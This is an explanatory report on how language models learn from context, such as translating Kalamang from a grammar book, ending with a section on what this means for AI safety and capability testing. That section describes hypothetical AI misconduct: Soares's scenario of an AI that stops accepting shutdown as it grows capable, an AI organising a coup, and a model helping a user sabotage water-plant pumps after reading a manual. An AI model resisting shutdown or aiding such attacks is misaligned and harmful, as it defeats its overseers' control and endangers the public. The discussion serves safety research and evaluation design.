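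But suppose the new language puts the verb first, and that order is equally rare in both familiar languages. Each new sentence is then equally unlikely under both, so the shares stay at 80 and 20 percent however much the model reads. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions become as good as possible with enough examples, but they assume that the right task was among those in training.

They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five sets of rules. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples when the prompts followed one of those five sets, but in-context learning failed when the prompts followed new rules. It also failed in a model trained on only one set, whose training never required inferring which set a text came from. Taken strictly, this theory implies that a model can't learn Kalamang unless it was already trained on Kalamang or something very like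 it.

### When choosing amounts to learning

That conclusion is much weaker if the model stores the features of languages separately. The six possible orders of subject, verb and object, combined with 20 yes-or-no features such as whether a language has definite articles, make 6 × 2²⁰, or about 6.3 million, possible grammars. People speak only about 7,000 languages, so nearly all of these grammars would be new to a model. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might cope with an unfamiliar task if it has learned to handle meaning and sentence structure separately. GPT-5.1 had to handle them separately with disguised Spanish, which has familiar grammar but unfamiliar words.

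"Choosing" is an even stranger description of learning vocabulary. Any of the 26⁶, or about 309 million, strings of six letters could in principle mean "bite", so a model that learns *koraru* has to get nearly all the information about which string is right from the context. That is a reasonable definition of learning. Someone who learns a ten-digit phone number also selects it from ten billion options, and we wouldn't say that they already knew it.

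The same count may help explain why vocabulary matters so much to the Kalamang scores. Picking one of those 6.3 million grammars takes about 23 yes-or-no questions, while picking one six-letter word takes about 28. The comparison is rough, because real words follow sound patterns that make them easier to guess, and a real grammar has far more than 20 features, as well as endings to memorise. Still, a model could predict much of a language's grammar from other languages, but hardly any of its words.

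The range of rules a model can handle in context depends on its training. The small models that Xie and colleagues trained on five sets of rules couldn't handle new ones. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's byte-predicting model, which met new rules in every training sequence, made progress on real languages. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can imitate a Bayesian predictor and still generalise to kinds of function absent from their training.

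Even a wide range has limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence given to a Bayesian predictor, and finds that for some tasks no prompt is enough and the model's weights have to change. The verb-first language is a simple case, since no number of sentences could teach it to a model trained only on the other two.

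### How Bayesian are real models?

If you reason in a strictly Bayesian way, you can't expect the next piece of evidence to raise or lower your prediction on average. In the example, the model starts by giving a verb-last sentence a 26 percent chance. If the first sentence has the verb last, the prediction for the next one rises to 65.4 percent. Otherwise, it falls to 12.2 percent. The weighted average, 0.26 × 65.4 + 0.74 × 12.2, is again 26 percent. This is called the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it.

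Some of the translation results are also hard to explain if models are ideal Bayesians, because more relevant information shouldn't make an ideal Bayesian do worse on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash translated into Guarani worse with the grammar than without it, and Qwen-Long lost most of its gain in translating from Kalamang when it received the second half of the book. The small models in the experiments by Xie and colleagues had similar faults. Their accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percent with the order of the same four examples, and in some settings they did better with no examples than with a few. Xie and colleagues suspect that a prompt's unusual format lowers the model's accuracy at first, and a grammar book may do the same.

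Still, models do rely less on their defaults as they read. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how closely Llama models' predictions follow the general frequency of words, which is a sensible default for a model that knows nothing about the text. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, this dependence fell quickly and then levelled off, generally at a lower level for larger models. The researchers also tested passages that switched from one article to another in the middle, and concluded that the dependence reflects how much the current text explains rather than how long it is.

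A model can still keep its default reading despite clear evidence against it. He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026), in *MWE-ECL*, gave eight recent models sentences such as "Riley spilled the beans", which normally means that Riley revealed a secret, in documents that had opened in a warehouse full of dried beans, sometimes 128,000 tokens earlier. When asked directly about the opening scene, the models identified it at least 98.9 percent of the time. When a model's default reading was wrong, it switched to the right one in 80.6 percent (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 100 percent of cases. The models had to answer with a single letter, and at least five had extended reasoning turned off, so they might do better if they could reason first.

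The same thing could happen with a new language. A model might be able to quote the rule that the verb comes last and still put the verb where it would go in English.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured how much of the benefit of examples comes from recognising a task. They assigned the examples' labels at random, so that, for example, a film review full of praise might be labelled "negative". A model can still recognise that it should judge whether reviews are positive or negative, but it can't learn which label goes with which kind of review.

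In another version, the researchers removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, such as 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. The model then had to learn what the labels meant from the examples. Because models tend to associate 0 with "negative", the researchers randomly reassigned the numbers for each prompt.

They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of various sizes on 16 datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but larger models and more examples hardly improved the results. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large models kept improving with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with the correct, ordinary labels.

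Pan and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who also found that training models to follow instructions strengthened their existing associations more than their ability to learn new ones. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked models' abilities to use existing associations and to learn new ones during pretraining, and found that the two compete. Models with more competition tended to be worse at in-context learning.

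The gain on Kalamang from adding the book must come from the book's content, not from recognising the task, because the prompt tells the model to translate even when it supplies no material. In the Zhuang experiment, a randomly chosen grammar rule, a control much like the random labels, barely helped. The effect of model size is also consistent with learning from context. The larger Llama 3 models did better on enciphered Manchu, and GPT-5 handled large invented grammars far better than its smaller versions did.

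However, a model can learn something new in this sense without learning any grammar. Learning that 1 means "positive" is much like learning that *bal* means "dog", since both attach a new label to a familiar idea. The distinction therefore can't show whether a model that translates Kalamang has learned more than vocabulary. Pan and colleagues similarly note that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition if the model matches the new labels to ideas from pretraining.

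### What a prompt can't change

The same question arises inside the network. To process a word, a transformer draws on information from other words, and it gives each one a share of its attention. Suppose that in one part of the network *koraru* gives 60 percent of its attention to *sorat*, 30 percent to *bal* and 10 percent to *se*. If you put a prompt in front that takes half of the attention, the shares become 30, 15 and 5 percent. In general:

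new share = old share × (1 − share taken by the prompt)

So *koraru* still gives *sorat* twice as much attention as *bal*. Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that within a single layer of the network, no prompt can change these proportions. A prompt can only shift the layer's output in a direction that doesn't depend on the sentence. Fine-tuning can change the proportions.

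Petrov and colleagues trained very small models to process lists of digits. They then tried to teach the models other tasks with a prefix, a set of numbers placed in front of the input at every layer and adjusted by training. Any written prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything a prefix can't.

| What the model had learned | What the prefix had to make it do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
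| To sort up, sort down, add one or add two, with no sign of which to do | One of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks | Sort up and then add one | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |
| Only to sort up | Sort down | 0% |

The first three rows are close to what this report has called recall, combination and acquisition, and only acquisition failed. Fine-tuning brought the model in the last row to 85 percent on sorting down, so the task wasn't too hard for it.

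This theory easily explains why GPT-4o-mini needed further training before it could reliably apply the grammar of disguised French given in its context. It doesn't explain as easily why Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse after fine-tuning on the Kalamang examples than with the same examples in its context. Fine-tuning can in principle achieve more than a prompt can, but a particular round of training may not.

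The limit may also matter less in large models. The model in the last row had one layer and a single attention head, the part that assigns these shares, so it had only one way to assign them across a list. A large model has many layers and heads, and a prompt that changes the output of one layer changes the input to the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in real language models, but the models still performed badly. The researchers therefore doubt that fixed attention is the reason prefixes work poorly.

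### A prompt for any function

In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi showed that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any smooth function on the surface of a sphere to any precision, if it has the right prefix. Greater precision takes a longer prefix but not a bigger model. Petrov had set out to prove the opposite, that prompting has a firm limit. He recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), that he looked for two functions that no single transformer could both compute when only the prompt changed, and couldn't find any.

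The method works like a lookup table. Suppose the prefix stores three pairs of numbers: 1 goes with 10, 2 with 20 and 3 with 60. If the input is 2.5, the model divides its attention about equally between the second and third pairs and returns roughly 40. More pairs make the answers more precise.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof. A prompt can't change how the words of the input attend to one another, but here they attend to the prompt, which contains the answers. The earlier limit also applies to a model with the weights it got from training, while in the later proof the researchers choose the weights. Petrov says it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces a model with this ability.

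*Ask, and it shall be given* makes the even broader claim that a single fixed-size transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Hsu and Lai proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) that a one-layer attention network, even with random, untrained weights, can approximate a broad class of functions if it has the right soft prompt, which consists of numbers that need not correspond to any words.

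These proofs rule out the simplest argument against acquisition, that a network with fixed weights can only do what it did before. But they have little bearing on learning Kalamang. Hsu and Lai calculate each soft prompt from the function they want, so the knowledge has to be in the prompt already, in a form the network can use directly. Visser wrote her grammar in English for linguists. A network with random weights could not use it, but a trained model can use at least part of it because it learned to read in training.

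### Extrapolating from training

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that a model extends patterns from its training data, and that the context determines which patterns it extends. They call this context-directed extrapolation. They deny that models reason the way people do, but they also reject the idea that models are "stochastic parrots", which produce whatever text is statistically likely without regard to its meaning. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, although the usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11.

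Their evidence is that models do worse as tasks become less familiar. In a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, GPT-4 found a working plan 35.6 percent of the time. When researchers replaced words such as "blue block" with unrelated ones but kept the puzzle's structure, GPT-4 succeeded at most 2 percent of the time. Models also do worse at arithmetic in base 9, and even at repeating a random sequence if its parts were rare in training.

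Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use the example of a new language to explain what they think models can't do. A student who has learned about verbs can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar ones. A linguist can also work out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language without being told what the classes are. The researchers think models can do only the equivalent of what the student does. When a model succeeds with examples in its context, they argue, the person who chose the examples has already done the harder part.

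This theory explains many of the language results well. GPT-5.1 translated better into disguised Marathi when it went through Hindi, because that was an easier extension of what it knew. GPT-5 made more mistakes in less familiar scripts. Five well-matched example sentences per word helped Gemini more than a whole book because they left less to work out.

The best reply is that depending on training doesn't put any particular skill out of reach. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point out that every existing theory of in-context learning relies on patterns from training, but a linguist also relies on years of study. They say that a test can reveal more advanced reasoning only if neither memory nor context-directed extrapolation could explain success. Almost any correct translation from Kalamang draws on both training and context, so if drawing on both is enough to count as extrapolation, no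 translation could count against the theory.

They also claim that in-context learning keeps a model close to the examples it has been given, which is easier to test. They add that a base model, one that has only been through pretraining, can't go beyond the most likely next word without examples. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several models without giving example outputs. The languages had deliberately unusual features, so familiar patterns often led to the wrong answer. The models' answers still shifted in the direction the rules required, and some matched the answer key exactly. Even the answers from Llama, a base model, did so, though less strongly. GPT-5 also followed small invented grammars almost perfectly without example translations, and it handled a very rare word order about as well as the English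 one.

Familiar patterns still strongly influenced what the models in Zimmerman and colleagues' study wrote, so Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues may be right about where models go wrong, even if they underestimate what models can do. The puzzle results they cite also come from GPT-4, now an old model. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions or examples. Working out the rules of such a game is more like the linguist's task than the student's.

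The Kalamang tests don't show whether a model could do the linguist's job, because the word list and the glosses already contain much of the analysis. In a more direct test, a model would get only untranslated text in an unfamiliar language and would have to sort the words into classes, then classify words it hadn't seen before.

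## What does the evidence imply for AI safety?

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests and test it for dangerous abilities. If the model can go on learning from whatever its users show it, some of its abilities may appear only after that work has finished. The worry comes down to a short argument:

1. Models in use acquire skills that training did not give them.
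2. Safety training and safety tests cover only the skills that a model had at the time.
3. A model's abilities can therefore grow in areas where nobody has trained it to behave safely or checked that it does.

Learning from context can make a model easier to misuse, even if the model has no harmful goals. Suppose testers ask a model to write a program that would damage the pumps at a water plant, and it fails because it doesn't know the obscure programming language the pumps use. The testers record that the model can't write the program, but a user who pastes in the language's manual might get one that works.

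### Soares on capabilities and alignment

This resembles a stronger argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) claims that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares expects that an AI will at some point become good at subjects far from anything in its training, such as bioengineering, and that its good behaviour won't extend as far.

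Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and other simulated worlds. The AI learns to let its operators remove it from a game, to leave the landscape alone and to give the right answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable, and its clear thinking carries over to new situations but its willingness to be shut down does not. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

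His reason is that very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. Nothing comparable pulls an AI towards one goal, because it can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal. Most goals are also easier to reach if nobody switches the AI off, so an AI that gets better at planning has more reason to drop the habit of accepting shutdown.

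Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, which they did because they enjoyed food and sex. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception instead of starting to want reproduction for its own sake.

A commenter under the post asked why clear thinking and determined pursuit of goals should develop together, even if they have the same underlying structure. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but learning to generate a lot of energy didn't enable anyone to make a lot of matter. An AI might likewise become an excellent scientist long before it cared about avoiding shutdown.

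### Pope's reply

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that humans made their sudden leap for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture passes on the equivalent of 120,000 updates in the time evolution takes to make one.

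AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result, so they don't waste learning on that scale. Pope therefore sees no huge store of wasted learning that an AI could suddenly start using. He thinks progress could still become very fast if AIs helped design better AIs or gathered their own training data. But he expects this to be less abrupt than the human leap, and researchers can already experiment with early versions of both.

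He also rejects the lesson about contraception, because each person learns their habits from scratch in the surroundings of their own time. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two separately trained models than one model in two situations.

Pope expects existing alignment techniques to survive most advances with some adjustment. RETRO, a design in which the model looks up text while it works, is probably his closest example to a model with a grammar book in its context. He thinks adding the lookup system could make the settings developers had found for training a model on human feedback work less well, and would make the model harder to analyse, but that ordinary engineering could fix both problems.

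Pope's post won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* points out that Pope's main argument is only that human history supports neither side, not that it supports his own. If Pope is right, Soares loses his best example, but Soares's reasoning about goals still needs an answer.

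Learning from context has something in common with both sides. When a model reads a Kalamang grammar, a single trained system encounters something new while its weights stay the same, and Pope says human history can't tell us about that situation. But the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, as an animal does when it dies.

Researchers are now working on ways to keep what a model learns in context, including cartridges, SIEVE and written notes, but the gains so far are modest. If these methods worked very well, models could build on one another's discoveries, and Pope's account of culture would become a reason for concern as well as reassurance.

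### Who has used Kalamang as evidence?

Soares and Pope both wrote before the Kalamang test existed. Since then, people have mostly cited the result as a sign of fast progress.

The best-known example is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Its opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. As part of his evidence, Aschenbrenner writes that Gemini 1.5 Pro learned a new language "from scratch" from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context. He doesn't name the language, but the description fits Kalamang.

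It is a little too generous. He says that the language is not on the internet, although Visser's grammar had been online since 2022. He also doesn't mention the separate example sentences, which probably accounted for much of the model's performance. He lists the result under "unhobbling", his word for removing obstacles that stop a model from using the ability it already has. Removing such obstacles isn't quite the same as acquiring a skill, and the essay doesn't distinguish between the two.

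*The One and a Half Gemini*, a commentary on Gemini 1.5, quotes Jeff Dean's description of the Kalamang result while discussing how strong Google's position had become. Neither the commentary nor Aschenbrenner uses the result to argue that a model's alignment will fail.

These discussions bear on safety mainly through the question of when dangerous AI might arrive. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) replies to Aschenbrenner that if language models can't reason about unfamiliar problems, dangerous AI is at least one major breakthrough away. The post gives the example of an AI that can't schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators and so could hardly organise a coup. Evidence that models can learn something unfamiliar would remove one reason to think dangerous AI is far off, whatever it implied about the models' values.

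### Did the models gain new skills?

Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate Kalamang with the grammar book in its context but not without it. Whether that counts as a new skill is less clear, since much of the benefit seems to come from the book's vocabulary and translated example sentences. GPT-5's success with small invented grammars is better evidence, because it had rules to apply and no translations to copy.

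*35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* suggests that examples may only help a model recall what it already knows. The post argues that if models could learn a new idea from a few examples, they should be able to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. This was a fair objection when models were failing at the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored only 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 percent, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the improvement, but the earlier failures no longer support the claim that models can't learn a new idea from a few examples.

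For safety testing, it hardly matters whether a manual teaches a model a skill or only reminds the model of it. If the manual helps a model attack a water plant, the plant is in as much danger either way. The argument would therefore still hold if its opening premise were weakened to the claim that some models can do things with the right material that they can't do without it. The language experiments establish this weaker claim beyond reasonable doubt.

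These results involve only a harmless skill, though, and one close to what models already do well. A model that learns Kalamang already knows how to translate and writes fluent English, so the results don't show that a model could learn just anything from its context. But a dangerous skill can also be a small step from a familiar one. Attacking an unfamiliar control system is still mostly programming, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got far better at the unfamiliar programming language Cangjie once it could search the documentation and run its code.

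### Does safety training cover what a model learns later?

Training can cover much more than testing, so the second premise is wrong to treat them alike. A test covers only what the testers try, whereas developers don't have to train a model on each skill separately. They can train a model not to help people poison others even if it has little information about poisons, and the model may apply the same principle when someone gives it a toxicology textbook.

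When a model learns Kalamang from a grammar book in its context, its weights don't change, so the new material can't erase whatever values the developers trained into the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can erase those values, at least in principle.

A model's behavior can change even when its weights don't. Gemini 1.5 Flash apparently picked up "he/she" from the Kalamang book without being asked to, and cartridges made models worse at following instructions. Neither result involved a harmful request, but both show that material meant to teach one thing can change how a model does other things.

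None of the language experiments measured values or safe behaviour. Researchers asked models for translations, glosses and answers to ordinary questions, but never for anything a model should refuse. The results therefore can't show whether a model's good behaviour extends to a skill it has just learned.

A ciphered language would be a good way to test whether a model still refuses harmful requests in a language it has just learned in context. Researchers could take harmful requests that the model refuses in English, put them into the ciphered language, and supply a word list and examples. They would then count how often the model understood a request and how often it refused. If it understood most of the requests but refused far fewer than it had in English, its ability to understand requests would have carried over better than its tendency to refuse harmful ones.

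GPT-5.1 seemed to have trouble decoding a disguised language and answering questions in it at the same time, so it might also miss the harm in a request written in one. But a model that barely understands a request will probably give poor help with it.

Even a large gap would fall well short of what Soares predicts. The AI he describes resists shutdown because it has become good at pursuing its own goals, and learning Kalamang doesn't make a model better at that. If anything, the Kalamang result is a small example of what the commenter described, an AI that learns something new with no sign of a change in its goals. This probably wouldn't change Soares's mind, since he wrote in 2022 that a model's good answers to moral questions were little evidence either way, and that most of the early evidence he expected had already arrived. That makes his claim hard to test on today's models, as he admits.

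The language evidence supports the narrow argument about unchecked abilities reasonably well, but it gives almost no support to the claim that alignment breaks down as abilities grow.

### What should a capability test include?

Someone who tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Kalamang without the grammar book would have concluded that it couldn't translate the language, and would have underestimated what it could do for a user who supplied the book.

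Other set-ups can have an equally large effect. Aschenbrenner cites results on multi-step tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The base version of GPT-4 completed 5 percent of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released completed 20 percent. With later training, better tools and better supporting software, the same pretrained model completed nearly 40 percent.

A test for dangerous abilities should therefore give the model whatever a determined user could plausibly give it. For the water plant, that means the controller's manual, some sample programs and somewhere to run code. The test shouldn't include a finished attack, just as a translation test shouldn't include the answers.

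The language experiments also suggest how to choose the material. Testers should include worked examples, since Gemini 1.5 Flash got much less from explanations alone. They shouldn't assume that more material improves the result. A tester who had given Qwen-Long only the full Kalamang book would have badly underestimated it, because it translated into English far better with half the book. It makes more sense to try several selections and report the best result than to average them, because an attacker needs only one that works.

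If users can download a model's weights, testers should also try training the model further. Training on other languages helped a small model make better use of Kalamang material, so training on a related subject could also make a model better at using a dangerous manual.

Running the test without the material is still worthwhile, because comparing the two scores shows whether the ability depends on the documents. If it does, restricting access to a particularly dangerous document might help, but the restriction would achieve little if the model does just as well without the document.

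A third comparison, with a person who has the same documents but no model, shows how much the model adds. Scores alone can understate this. Tanzer and Gemini scored about the same when translating into Kalamang, but Tanzer's translations took him weeks. A model that only matches a patient expert could still be dangerous in the hands of someone with no patience or expertise, so testers should measure time and effort as well as the final score.

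Tests of refusals also need the manual. Without it, a model may decline to write the pump program because it can't, as a cautious model might decline to translate Kalamang without a grammar book. Testers have to ask again with the manual in the model's context to learn whether it would help when it can.

Developers can't test a model on every document that a user might find, and some of those documents won't exist until after the model's release. They can repeat the tests when an important new manual or tool appears, but they will still cover only a sample. Safety training that carries over to new skills would be more useful than any list of tested skills, so it is important to measure whether the training carries over.
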